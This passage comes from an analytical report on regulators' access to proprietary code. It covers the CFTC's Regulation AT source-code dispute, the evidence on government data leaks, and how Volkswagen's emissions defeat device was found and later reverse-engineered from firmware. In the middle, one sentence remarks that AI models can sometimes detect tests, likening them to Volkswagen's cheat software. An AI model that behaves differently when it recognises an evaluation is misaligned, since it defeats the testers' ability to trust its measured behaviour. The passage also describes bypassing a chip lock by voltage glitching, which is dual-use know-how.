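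All of these duties have exceptions. The Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosure that the law does not authorise, and the Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality, because Congress might later decide that disclosure serves the public. Section 8 also lets the CFTC share information with foreign authorities if it is satisfied that they will disclose it only in legal proceedings under their own laws. A trading firm's code could therefore be disclosed in a foreign court without anyone at the CFTC breaking a rule.

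The EPA and the FDA have similar confidentiality duties. The Clean Air Act lets a car maker claim trade-secret protection for information it gives the EPA, except emission data. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it an offence to reveal or profit from trade secrets obtained through the FDA's inspections and product reviews. Both agencies have held trade secrets for decades, including pesticide formulas at the EPA and drug formulas at the FDA. The Supreme Court observed that Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after the 1978 law weakened the protection of its secrets. Companies evidently accept the risk when they must submit secrets to get a valuable permission. This does not show that nothing leaks, and a trading firm gets no such permission in return for its code.

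### The evidence on leaks

Eighteen commenters on the 2015 proposal warned that hackers or others might steal source code from government systems. In his dissent, Giancarlo gathered evidence for this fear to show that the confidentiality statutes offered "little assurance". The law-firm blog Crowell Trade Secrets Trends agreed, correctly noting that rules and punishments do not improve a network's technical security. However, Giancarlo's examples vary a lot in how well they support his argument.

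The largest was the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency. Intruders had access for about a year and obtained 21.5 million personnel records, and the agency failed a security audit six months after discovering the breach. This is strong evidence that a federal agency can lose sensitive files on a huge scale and be slow to fix its security. But the OPM held a central database covering millions of people, whereas the CFTC would have held only the code it had demanded.

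The case of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is smaller but more relevant, because the OCC supervises national banks and holds confidential information about companies. In October 2016 the OCC disclosed that an employee had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring, and could not find the drives when the agency asked for them back. Better defences against outside hackers would not have helped, since the person was an insider. Giancarlo did not claim that anyone else had obtained the files.

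He also wrote that hackers had breached the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Federal Reserve in the six months after the CFTC's first proposal. That is doubtful. The Federal Reserve breaches that Reuters reported in mid-2016 dated from 2011 to 2015, and the incidents that the FDIC reported to Congress that spring mainly involved departing employees who had copied data onto portable devices. If anything, the FDIC incidents strengthen the lesson from the OCC's thumb drives.

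The evidence about the CFTC itself is thin. Giancarlo said that the agency had "an imperfect record" with confidential information and that its existing special-call process had suffered operational errors and inadvertent disclosures. As a sitting commissioner he was in a position to know, but he gave no dates, amounts or consequences. He also mentioned that a denial-of-service attack had crashed the CFTC's servers on the day the OCC disclosed its loss. Such an attack overloads a server with traffic but does not by itself let the attacker read any files, so the crash is little evidence about the safety of source code. A ranking he cited, which placed government last for cybersecurity among 18 sectors, is also little evidence because it lumped together federal, state and local agencies.

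The best example came to light after he wrote. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its electronic filing system the year before, and it later charged a group of people with trading on unpublished earnings announcements stolen from the system. The breach was close to what the commenters feared, because a market regulator had lost secrets of immediate value to traders.

Giancarlo's dissent gives no example of a regulator leaking source code. This is weak reassurance, because a firm whose code leaked would have good reason to keep quiet, and a thief who traded on it might never be noticed. Agencies had also seldom demanded code, which helps explain the lack of examples. Massad said the CFTC had protected the code it obtained, but this covers only a few cases, and he was the agency's head at the time.

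Another problem with citing leaks as an argument against the special call is that the CFTC keeps code on the same systems, in the care of the same employees, whether it obtains the code by special call or by subpoena. Giancarlo accepted subpoenas, so his evidence supports limits on how the agency holds code, whatever legal route it uses. The subpoena helps only indirectly, by giving the firm a chance to negotiate those limits.

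### Where the code stays

Giancarlo proposed such limits. He wrote that the CFTC could promise to review code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to return all of it afterward. The CFTC's notice had listed both kinds of review, but only as steps that staff "could specify", and it did not mention returning copies. The rule itself required none of these precautions. Giancarlo said that the commission had rejected several of his suggested changes but did not say whether these limits were among them.

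The measures guard against different dangers.

| Measure | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code at the firm's offices | Theft from the agency, since no copy leaves the building | The firm controls what staff see |
| Copy on a computer with no network connection | Hackers working remotely | An insider with a thumb drive |
| Copy on agency systems with controlled access | Curiosity among other staff | Hackers who get into the network |
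| Return of copies after the review | Theft years later | Copies that nobody recorded |

Reading the code at the firm's offices protects it best, and would often be enough for a review after a market disruption. But staff have to trust that the code they are shown is the code that ran. They could test this by having the firm replay that day's market data through the program and comparing the result with the exchange's record of the firm's orders. A mismatch would show that the firm had produced the wrong version or the wrong settings, although a match would not rule out a hidden line that did not run that day. The firm could also watch which files interested the staff, which matters mainly when they suspect manipulation rather than an accident.

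In that situation the agency has a better reason to hold its own copy, and a computer with no network connection is the obvious place for it. The OCC's thumb drives show that the agency would also need to block the computer's ports, log who used it, and count the copies. Returning copies would also help, because a file the agency no longer holds cannot be exposed in its next breach. This may conflict with the agency's need to keep evidence, so a workable rule would probably let it keep the copy until any case had ended.

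None of these measures addresses what staff remember. An analyst who has spent a month with a firm's code knows its methods and may later work for a rival. The rule on former employees forbids disclosing those methods, but the firm would find it very hard to prove that a program the analyst later wrote drew on its code. Trading firms already accept the same risk whenever one of their own programmers leaves.

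The CFTC could easily have required on-site or offline review, since it treated both as practical in its own notice. That would have answered most of the objection about leaks, but left open whether the agency needed a subpoena.

### The precedent abroad

Giancarlo warned that the rule would weaken American objections to foreign demands for code, and his main example was China. In 2015 China's banking regulator was pursuing rules that would have required companies selling technology to Chinese banks to hand over source code. The US government objected, and China suspended the rules that spring. His other example was Germany, whose chancellor, he said, wanted her government to examine the code behind Google and Facebook because she disliked their coverage of her administration. Angela Merkel had actually called for the companies to make their algorithms more transparent to the public, which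 would not have required the government to hold any code.

The Chinese plan made disclosing source code a condition of sale for every supplier, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Many of those suppliers competed with Chinese companies, so their code could have ended up benefiting a rival, which is the kind of harm Monsanto complained of. The CFTC, by contrast, wanted code from firms trading in markets it supervises, and it had no trading business of its own to help. Diplomats can defend that distinction, but it is easier to defend when their own government's rules are narrow. The 2015 version of Regulation AT, with its open-ended right of inspection, would have been an awkward example for American negotiators.

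The United States later wrote a similar distinction into the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect on 1 July 2020, two weeks before the CFTC published its withdrawal of Regulation AT. Article 19.16 forbids a government to require access to source code owned by a person of another member country, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. But it lets a regulator or court require the owner to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

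The clause would not have protected an American trading firm from the CFTC, because it covers only owners from the other two countries. The 2016 special call would probably have fitted the exception if used on a Canadian firm trading in Chicago, since the CFTC meant to use it after particular events. But Crowell Trade Secrets Trends complained that the proposal gave the commissioners no guidance on when to approve a call. The 2015 version is harder to classify, since a standing right to inspect is not obviously a "specific" inspection. A regulator that demanded source code from every foreign maker before allowing a sale would come closest to what the clause forbids. It is unclear whether the clause covers model weights, because they are not source code in the ordinary sense.

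The exception also depends on the regulator protecting what it receives. A rule requiring staff to read code at the firm's offices or on an offline computer would meet that condition more clearly than the CFTC's 2016 text did.

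## How Volkswagen's defeat device was found

University researchers measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars on the road, and engineers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's clean-air regulator, then ruled out the company's innocent explanations. When CARB and the EPA made clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen told them what the software did. Neither agency's account of the investigation mentions anyone reading the software before Volkswagen confessed. Many people believe that the EPA caught Volkswagen by reading its engine software, and the agencies' announcement encouraged this belief. Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device, VW responds* reported, much as the announcement did, that the EPA and CARB "uncovered the defeat device software".

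### A test that a car could recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars were allowed to emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The main test of the limit was FTP-75, a simulated city drive. A technician drives the car in place on a test stand, called a dynamometer, following a schedule of speeds on a screen while instruments collect and analyse the exhaust. The schedule covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes of driving, with 23 stops. It begins with a cold engine in a laboratory at 68 to 86 degrees Fahrenheit and ends, after a ten-minute pause, by repeating the opening phase with the engine warm.

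The EPA fixes the driving schedule to the second so that results from different cars and laboratories are comparable, and it publishes the schedule so that makers know what they have to meet. But nobody's ordinary driving matches those speeds and times exactly. The steering wheel also hardly moves during the test, because the car stays in place. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to tell whether a test was under way. The car had ordinary reasons to measure all of these, so the cheat needed no special sensor. AI models can sometimes detect tests too, although their testers can vary the questions more easily than the EPA can vary its schedule.

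Checks on older cars had the same weakness. The rules required tests of cars with at least 50,000 miles on them, but these tests were also run on a dynamometer, so software that could detect the test in a new car could still detect it years later. The EPA had reason to know that dynamometer tests weren't enough, because in 1998 seven makers of heavy truck engines had settled charges that their software weakened emission controls during steady highway driving. The agency later introduced on-road checks for trucks but didn't extend them to cars.

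### Three cars on the road

A small study at West Virginia University produced the measurements that exposed Volkswagen. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average 4 to 7 times the NOx that European limits allowed. That finding led the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, to hire the West Virginia team to test diesels sold under the stricter American limits. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

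*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) covers three cars, labelled A, B and C. The EPA later identified A as a Volkswagen Jetta and B as a Volkswagen Passat, and C was a BMW X5. The Jetta and Passat had the same 2.0-litre engine but different systems for removing nitrogen oxides (NOx) from the exhaust. The Jetta had a lean NOx trap, which stores NOx and periodically converts it to nitrogen. The Passat and the BMW used selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution into the exhaust, where it reacts with the NOx on a catalyst.

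The team rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner. They scanned all three for fault codes and found none. They put portable analysers in the cars and drove them warm on up to five routes in California, repeating most routes. The table gives average NOx in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the 0.043-gram limit in brackets.

| Route | Jetta (A) | Passat (B) | BMW X5 (C) |
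|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.61 (14) | 0.34 (8) | 0.05 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.99 (23) | 0.81 (19) | 0.07 (1.6) |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.51 (35) | 0.67 (16) | 0.41 (9.5) |
| City, San Diego | 1.48 (34) | 0.68 (16) | not driven |
| City, San Francisco | not driven | 0.82 (19) | 0.05 (1.2) |

The two Volkswagens also easily passed the FTP-75 test at CARB's laboratory in El Monte. The Jetta emitted 0.022 grams of NOx per kilometre and the Passat 0.016. The Jetta therefore emitted almost 70 times as much NOx in the hills as in the laboratory.

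Neither measurement error nor extra weight could explain a gap of that size. When the team ran their portable equipment alongside CARB's laboratory instruments, the NOx readings differed by only 5 to 19 percent over whole test cycles. The analysers, the driver and a passenger made the cars about a tenth heavier than in the official test, which would raise emissions somewhat, but starting with a warm engine should have lowered them. On a trip of almost 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, the Passat averaged six times the limit. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control, so the exhaust equipment could evidently work outside the laboratory.

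Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject less urea so that the tank needed refilling less often. They took the laboratory results as further confirmation that the two cars were "operating as intended", unaware that the cars' software was designed to produce those results. They also warned that a sample of three cars could not support general conclusions.

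Their caution was reasonable, because high emissions on the road were common. An October analysis (ICCT, 2014) of 15 diesel cars from several makers, covering more than 140 hours of driving, found that they averaged about seven times the European limit. A regulator who saw only the road results could have concluded that diesel exhaust treatment works badly in traffic. But the difference between road and laboratory results needed explaining, and the BMW showed that at least one maker could come close to the limit on most routes.

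### From excess emissions to a confession

The report came out in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen told CARB and the EPA that technical faults and unusual driving conditions explained the results. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars, in which dealers installed new software. In the statement of facts that accompanied its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that a software update from around that time also used the steering-wheel angle to detect tests more precisely. Engineers had suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and wearing out their exhaust parts. The regulators had accepted the repair on Volkswagen's word, which allowed the company to improve its defeat device.

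To check Volkswagen's claims, CARB began testing a 2012 Passat with the new software on 6 May 2015. The software reduced NOx on the road but left it far above the expected level, and the car even failed the limit on some of the official cycles. CARB's engineers then tried a test that Volkswagen had not planned for, repeatedly running the middle phase of FTP-75 on the dynamometer. The car injected more urea at the start, but not enough to keep NOx from rising as the test went on, even though the catalyst was hot enough to work. The engineers also asked why the car's on-board diagnostic system, which should warn the driver of faults in the emission controls, had detected none.

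The repeated phase was still a black-box test. It kept the laboratory's controlled conditions and departed only from the sequence the car expected, so Volkswagen could no longer blame traffic, hills or weather. But the test could not show why the car behaved this way. A badly designed urea system might have produced the same rising curve.

CARB shared its results with Volkswagen on 8 July 2015. The company needed certificates for its 2016 diesel models, and both agencies said they would not approve them until it explained the emissions. On 19 August a Volkswagen employee told CARB officials, against his superiors' instructions, that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted this on 3 September, according to CARB (2015). DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) reported that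 Volkswagen disclosed that three generations of cars had a second calibration (a set of engine settings) meant to run only during certification testing.

On 18 September the EPA issued its notice of violation, and CARB also sent the company a letter. The notice alleged that the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of NOx in normal use, depending on the type of driving. The Congressional Research Service counted roughly 499,000 of these cars in the United States and reported that Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. According to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*, the company agreed to a partial settlement of up to $14.7 billion in June 2016, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

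carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* quotes Richard Corey, CARB's executive officer, crediting the confession to "dogged detective work in the lab". That is fair, but the lab had found a contradiction, which did not prove that a defeat device existed. Volkswagen had stalled for about 14 months while it had only measurements to answer. It confessed eight weeks after receiving CARB's results, with a year's diesel sales at stake. The agencies could withhold the certificates without such proof, for as long as they remained unsatisfied. The CFTC had no comparable leverage over trading firms.

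The discovery also depended largely on luck. The cheating began with the 2009 models and went undetected through six years of certification before a $69,000 study prompted the inquiry. The ICCT had chosen the Volkswagens as examples of two ways of cleaning exhaust and did not suspect the company. Regulators could hardly have relied on similar luck to catch another manufacturer.

### What the law counts as a defeat device

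The federal definition of a defeat device has two parts, the first of which is the auxiliary emission control device, or AECD. The regulations for cars, as republished by the website CustomsMobile, define an AECD as any element of design that senses temperature, speed, engine revolutions, gear, manifold vacuum or any other parameter to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate any part of the emission controls. Modern cars have many AECDs, most of them lawful. The definition covers software because code that reads a temperature and closes a valve is an element of design, just as a mechanical switch is.

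A defeat device is an AECD that makes the emission controls less effective under conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The eCFR gives this wording in its rules for heavy vehicles, and the rules for cars use the same test. For cars there are four exceptions:

- The federal test procedure already includes substantially the same conditions.
- The AECD is necessary to protect the vehicle against damage or accident.
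- The AECD does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The vehicle is an emergency vehicle, such as an ambulance, that might otherwise lose power because of a problem with its emission controls.

The definition of a defeat device does not mention intent or recognising a test. A device that weakens emission controls in normal driving can be illegal even if its designers never thought about the test, unless an exception applies. The Clean Air Act separately bans parts whose principal effect is to bypass emission controls, and under that ban it matters whether the seller knew or should have known.

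A diesel's software might reduce exhaust-gas recirculation below 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Recirculation feeds some exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and so produces less NOx. The software is an AECD because it senses temperature and weakens an emission control in response. The exception for tested conditions doesn't apply because FTP-75 runs in a warm laboratory, so the maker would have to rely on the exception for damage. Cold exhaust does leave deposits that can jam the recirculation valve, but the maker would need evidence that the damage begins near 50 degrees rather than at 20.

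European law has a similar exception. In July 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Volkswagen cars whose exhaust gas recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. It held that the exception covers only immediate risks of damage that would make driving dangerous, and cannot justify a device that would operate for most of the year. American regulations don't spell out those limits, so carmakers there have more room to argue that a device qualifies.

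An engine-protection routine is easier to defend. Suppose a car is pulling a trailer up a long hill, its coolant nears boiling point, and the software cuts exhaust recirculation to reduce the heat reaching the coolant. This weakens the emissions controls in a situation that some drivers will meet, but it prevents damage and ends when the engine cools. If the maker lowered the trigger to a temperature that the engine reaches on any summer motorway, the same code would be hard to justify, so the routine's legality can depend on the value of one parameter.

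Sensing the steering wheel's position can have a legitimate purpose, though it looks the most suspicious. Stability control compares the direction in which the driver steers with the way the car is turning. On a dynamometer that drives only two wheels, it may react as if the car were skidding, so a maker may have good reason to detect the test stand and switch stability control off. If this doesn't affect the emission controls, it is not an auxiliary emission control device (AECD). Volkswagen used the same signal to decide how thoroughly to clean the exhaust, which the exceptions in the defeat-device rules did little to excuse.

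Volkswagen might have invoked the exception for damage, since running the emissions controls at full strength wore out parts of the exhaust system. It pleaded guilty and never made that argument at an American trial. If the argument had succeeded, any maker could have installed parts too weak for the job and then claimed the right to switch them off.

### Why the duty to disclose failed

The EPA already had legal authority to learn about the software. A maker's application for a certificate must list every AECD and the parameters it senses and controls, justify each AECD that makes the emission controls less effective, and explain why none of them is a defeat device. Section 208 of the Clean Air Act also lets the EPA demand any information it reasonably needs to judge whether a maker is complying, and lets its staff inspect and copy records. The section does not exclude source code. The CFTC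 sought roughly the same standing access to company files in 2015.

The carmaker also bears the burden of proof. Under the rules for cars reproduced by J. J. Keller, it must show to the EPA's satisfaction that a design contains no strategy that unnecessarily weakens emission controls in normal driving, once the agency has designated that design for investigation.

The disclosure duty failed because the maker writes the list. Volkswagen left out the switch, and nothing else in the application revealed the omission. Makers run most certification tests themselves, and the EPA retests a minority of models. Before 2015 those retests used the same public driving schedules, so they didn't catch the switch, which was there to pass them. The EPA could also demand information, but it had to know what to ask for, and until May 2014 it had no particular reason to ask about these cars.

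A history of small penalties may have further weakened the duty to disclose. In 1974 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle an EPA complaint that it had not disclosed temperature-sensing switches that affected emission controls on some 1973 models. It broke the same duty again four decades later. A payment of that size was unlikely to deter a large car maker, although the 1974 case alone is little evidence of what its engineers were thinking in the 2000s.

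The duty to disclose AECDs was still useful. A certificate covers only cars that match the application, so a maker that leaves out an AECD sells cars without a valid certificate, whatever the device does. The EPA can bring a case for the omission before it settles the harder question of whether the device is justified. Disclosure is therefore the safer choice for a maker whose device might be justified. Volkswagen's switch was clearly not justified, and listing it honestly would have meant no certificate, so the company had nothing to gain from disclosing it unless it expected the EPA to find out.

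### Testing after the confession

On 25 September 2015, a week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told car makers it would add screening for defeat devices to its testing (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). It warned that the extra tests might delay certificates, but did not describe the tests. Christopher Grundler, who ran the agency's transportation office, said makers did not need to know what they were. CARB also wrote to makers to say it would use enhanced procedures for diesels.

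The EPA needed no new law to run secret tests. Its rules already allowed it to use any driving cycle and conditions that a driver might reasonably meet when investigating a possible defeat device, and the eCFR has a similar rule for heavy vehicles. Before 2015 the agency had rarely used this power on cars. When tests are secret, an honest maker can't check in advance that its car will pass. The EPA reduced this problem by using the new tests only as a screen. It questioned the maker about any odd result, but the public test schedules still set the limits.

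Screening produced results within six weeks. CARB's letter of 2 November reported tests on a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg, both with a larger 3.0-litre engine that Volkswagen's confession had not covered. According to the EPA, these cars ran in a low-emission mode when they sensed the start of the federal test, and began to switch out of it exactly one second after the test's initial phases ended. NOx then rose to as much as nine times the limit. Volkswagen and Audi officials met the agencies later that month and, according to CARB, said that the issue extended to all their 3.0-litre diesels from the 2009 to 2016 model years. The September confession had been incomplete, and testing had to correct it too. The regulators had an advantage this time because they already knew that the company cheated.

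The same screening led to Fiat Chrysler. On 12 January 2017 the EPA issued a notice alleging that about 104,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups contained at least eight undisclosed AECDs, one of which shut off exhaust-gas recirculation at highway speed. The agency did not yet claim that these were defeat devices, because failing to disclose them was already a violation. Fiat Chrysler replied that its strategies were justified, and the exceptions leave room for that kind of dispute. It agreed in 2019 to a settlement totalling about $800 million, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge in 2022.

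Fiat Chrysler's objection to road tests is more reasonable. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder's *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars* describes the West Virginia team's tests of five of the company's diesel vehicles, both on a dynamometer and on the road. The company replied in Automotive Testing Technology International that a plaintiffs' law firm appeared to have commissioned the work, and it disputed the comparison of road results with laboratory limits. Road tests do add hills, traffic and the weight of the equipment. The United States also has no on-road NOx limit for cars, so a high reading justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The team's laboratory tests partly answered the objection by letting readers compare the same vehicles in both settings.

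The European Union responded to this problem by setting a legal limit for on-road emissions. Its working group had been preparing on-road tests since before the scandal. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test drive on public roads with portable measuring equipment, and could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit. The EU later cut this to 1.43 times. Each trip differs, so a car can't recognise the test by matching it to a stored schedule. But the rules still limit the temperatures, altitudes and trip lengths that the test covers, and a maker could weaken the emission controls outside those limits without failing.

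Europe also adopted something close to the American list. Before 2016 it banned defeat devices but did not make car makers describe their emission strategies when they applied for approval. A 2016 regulation required a confidential file that explains which strategies operate, under what conditions, and which are likely to be active during the official tests. The approval authority may keep the file or leave it with the maker, in which case it dates the file and can inspect it at any time while the approval lasts. This resembles the repository in the CFTC's 2015 proposal, except that it covers descriptions of software and not the code. A dishonest maker could still leave a strategy out, so regulators rely on the road test to catch omissions.

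As of August 2026, US federal rules still defined AECDs and defeat devices in the same terms. Regulators have also continued to question manufacturers during certification. Cummins, which supplied diesel engines for Ram pickups, began an internal review in 2019 after the EPA and CARB raised concerns while it was seeking certification for that year's trucks. It later agreed to a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest under the Clean Air Act, over alleged defeat devices in about 630,000 trucks and undisclosed AECDs in about 330,000 more.

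In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' on-board diagnostics. This mainly benefits workshops and sellers of kits that strip emission controls from trucks already on the road. Civil penalties for tampering remain available, and a maker must still list its auxiliary emission control devices to obtain a certificate. The number of cars the EPA screens with undisclosed tests matters more for catching another case like Volkswagen's, and the agency can reduce that number without changing any rule.

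## What reading the code showed in the Volkswagen, Fiat Chrysler and Toyota cases

Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its diesel cars had a second calibration, but it did not publish the software. By the end of that year an outsider had found the switch in his own car, and in 2017 a university team reported finding it in hundreds of versions of the engine software. They worked from firmware, without source code from Volkswagen or Bosch. Two teams reviewed Toyota's engine software with access to the source code, and they reached very different conclusions about whether it was dangerous.

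### Getting the software out of the car

Felix Domke, a German developer of embedded software, owned a 2013 Volkswagen Sharan and wanted to know what the car was doing. He had no experience with engine controllers. In a blog post, *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), he described paying about €150 on eBay for a second-hand Bosch controller from a Passat, similar to the one in his own car, so that he could experiment at his desk. Copying the chip's program required a password. In *Software Defined Emissions*, a talk at a hackers' congress in December 2016, Domke explained that he lowered the chip's supply voltage until it began to malfunction. About one start in ten, the lock failed and he could copy the firmware.

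The firmware contained no readable text, so Domke started from signals he could recognise, such as the steering wheel angle, and traced every function that used them. His biggest help was a symbol file, which names the addresses in a program. His file belonged to a slightly different version of the software, so he had to match the two versions function by function.

He then checked his reading against the car. He recorded about 50 internal variables a second through the diagnostic port while the car ran the official European test on a dynamometer. The car injected an acceptable amount of urea solution as long as it followed the test schedule, and in his run the dosing stopped as soon as the car left the schedule. Domke corrected people who concluded that Volkswagens never cleaned their exhaust on the road. The street mode also injected urea in some conditions, and he did not claim to know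 how much less it injected overall. He had found the switch and what triggered it, but only measurements on the road could show how much pollution it caused.

### Matching a drive against the test

Bosch's documents call the function an "acoustic condition", probably because it was first used to change fuel injection, which affects how loudly a diesel engine knocks. Contag and colleagues, including Domke, reconstructed the logic from these documents and the firmware.

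1. When the engine starts, the software checks the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. If all are within limits, it selects test mode.
2. A clock starts once the car passes a set speed, and the software adds up the distance driven.
3. For each moment on the clock, it looks up the shortest and longest distances that would fit a known emissions test.
4. If the actual distance falls outside those limits, it rules out that test for the rest of the drive.
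5. Once it has ruled out every stored test, it switches to street mode.

On FTP-75, the American test, a car covers about 5.8 kilometres in the first 505 seconds and about 12 kilometres in the first 1,372. If the stored curves allow half a kilometre either way (the real margins vary by curve), a commuter who has driven 5.5 kilometres after 505 seconds is within the limits of 5.3 and 6.3, so her car stays in test mode. She then turns onto a faster road and has covered 17 kilometres by 1,372 seconds. The software rules out FTP-75 as soon as she crosses the upper curve, and the test stays ruled out even if she meets slow traffic later in the trip.

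The same arithmetic may explain the dynamometer test that CARB used to cast doubt on Volkswagen's account. After 867 seconds, a car that starts with the middle phase of FTP-75 has covered only about 6.2 kilometres, while a car on the official schedule has covered roughly 8.

The check for whether a car is being tested can be crude as long as it never mistakes a real test for ordinary driving. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors' Cadillacs ruled out a test whenever the air conditioner was running, because testers kept it off. Volkswagen's check became more elaborate. Bosch's documents from 2005 show no test curves, those from 2007 show five pairs, and later firmware had ten.

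Some of the later curves were very loose. One pair matched ten different official tests and could also match an ordinary trip to work. In Passat software from December 2014, Contag and colleagues found an added condition for the loose curves: if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software concluded that the car was not being tested. Domke had seen the same change in the software for the American recall and guessed that it was made because cars were staying in test mode too often. Volkswagen's guilty plea confirmed this a few weeks later. He reached his guess by reading the code together with the recall notice, which identified the two versions to compare.

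### From one car to 963 firmware images

Contag and colleagues then automated the search. They took most of their firmware from erWin, a portal where Volkswagen supplies repair shops with official software, and the rest from car tuners, who modify engine software for more power. They also got Bosch's descriptions of its software, known as function sheets, from tuning sites. They could not be certain these documents were authentic, but they confirmed that key parts matched the firmware.

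Its tool, CurveDiff, uses static analysis, meaning it examines a program without running it. Bosch's software has a standard function for looking up a value on a stored curve. CurveDiff searches for pairs of calls to this function that use the same input but different curves, where the software compares both results with the same third number. In a test-cycle check, the input is time and the third number is distance. CurveDiff then extracts the two curves and compares them with the published test schedules. It does not rely on names or symbol files, so a maker could not defeat it just by relabelling the function.

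| Result | Firmware images |
|---|---|
| Submitted to the tool | 963 |
| Timed out or could not be processed | 39 |
| Successfully analysed | 924 |
| Contained a test-cycle check | 406 |
| Had at least one active pair of curves | 333 |
| Check could change exhaust-gas recirculation | at least 268 |
| Settings actually made it do so | 247 |

The code for the check was present in 406 images, but the settings left it active in only 333. In the other 73, every pair of curves was impossible to satisfy because the upper limit was set to zero and the lower limit to the largest value the software could store. The tool found the check switched off in six images for Volkswagen's Amarok pickup from April 2013 and active in four from the following month. A reviewer who saw the code but not the settings would have reached the same verdict on all ten.

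The temperature limits at engine start are another example. In one version, the software required the coolant, fuel and oil to be between −50 and 140 degrees Celsius, a range that covers practically any car that starts. Someone who read the code without the numbers might have thought the function operated only in narrow laboratory conditions.

The split between code and settings also makes it harder to say who was responsible. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled them for their own cars.

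The 44 percent figure is a share of the images the team could collect, which included many successive versions for the same models, so it doesn't show what share of Volkswagen's diesels cheated. Some of the images with active curves dated from 2016, after Volkswagen's confession, but those cars may not still have been cheating, because a repair could leave the check in place and make the settings for both modes the same. To tell whether an image cheated, the team would have had to trace what the check controlled, and it did this automatically only for exhaust-gas recirculation.

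CurveDiff took less than two minutes per image on average, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test. But it followed a year-long investigation, according to UC San Diego, one of the universities involved, and it could look for only one design of defeat device. It analysed each function separately, so a manufacturer could have evaded it by spreading the check over several functions. It would also miss any device that recognised a test by other signs, such as temperature, engine torque or time since the engine started.

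### Timers and load limits

The diesel Fiat 500X, which Fiat Chrysler sold in Europe, used the time since the engine started to limit when its NOx trap could be purged. The trap has to be purged regularly, which uses extra fuel. Contag and colleagues found two parallel sets of rules for purging in the car's firmware, but no test curves. Bosch's function sheet labelled one set "homologation", the European term for official approval of a car, and the other "real driving". The homologation rules allowed a purge to start only in the first 1,600 seconds of driving and before the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. The European test at the time lasted 1,180 seconds.

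Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may have been literally true, since the software used a timer, which doesn't detect test conditions. The strongest evidence of the timer's purpose came from the labels in Bosch's documents. Without those labels, the firmware would have shown only two sets of numbers and a time limit.

Domke met a similar difficulty with the Opel Zafira, whose controller General Motors had developed. The car reduced its urea dosing above 145 kilometres per hour, while the European test never went above 120. It also reduced dosing when the air pressure fell to the level found at about 850 metres above sea level, and Europe's highest test centre was at about 800. It reduced exhaust-gas recirculation when engine load exceeded limits just above the loads that occur in the test. Domke accepted that an engine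 needs less recirculation under heavy load, but once a driver had exceeded the limit, even briefly, the car stayed in the dirtier mode until the engine next idled at low speed.

To test this, Domke's team held the engine at 2,000 revolutions per minute, briefly exceeded the limit and then returned to exactly the same speed and load. The recirculation valve went from about 65 percent open to about 50 percent, and the engine emitted considerably more NOx. Domke also told the German parliament's inquiry into diesel emissions, in written evidence, that the Zafira hardly ever ran in its cleaner mode in normal traffic, even with a careful driver.

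Opel replied that it had no test detection, because a car driven on the street exactly as in the test would behave the same way. Domke pointed out that this was also true of Volkswagen's cars. That is a good answer to Opel's argument as stated, but the two designs differ. Volkswagen's software compared the drive with a specific test schedule, while Opel's reacted to speed, load, temperature and pressure, all of which can be relevant to how an engine works.

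### The legal bar on outside readers

Domke worked in Germany. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including the software in a car they own. Domke's voltage trick would clearly have counted as bypassing such a lock. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Copyright Office.

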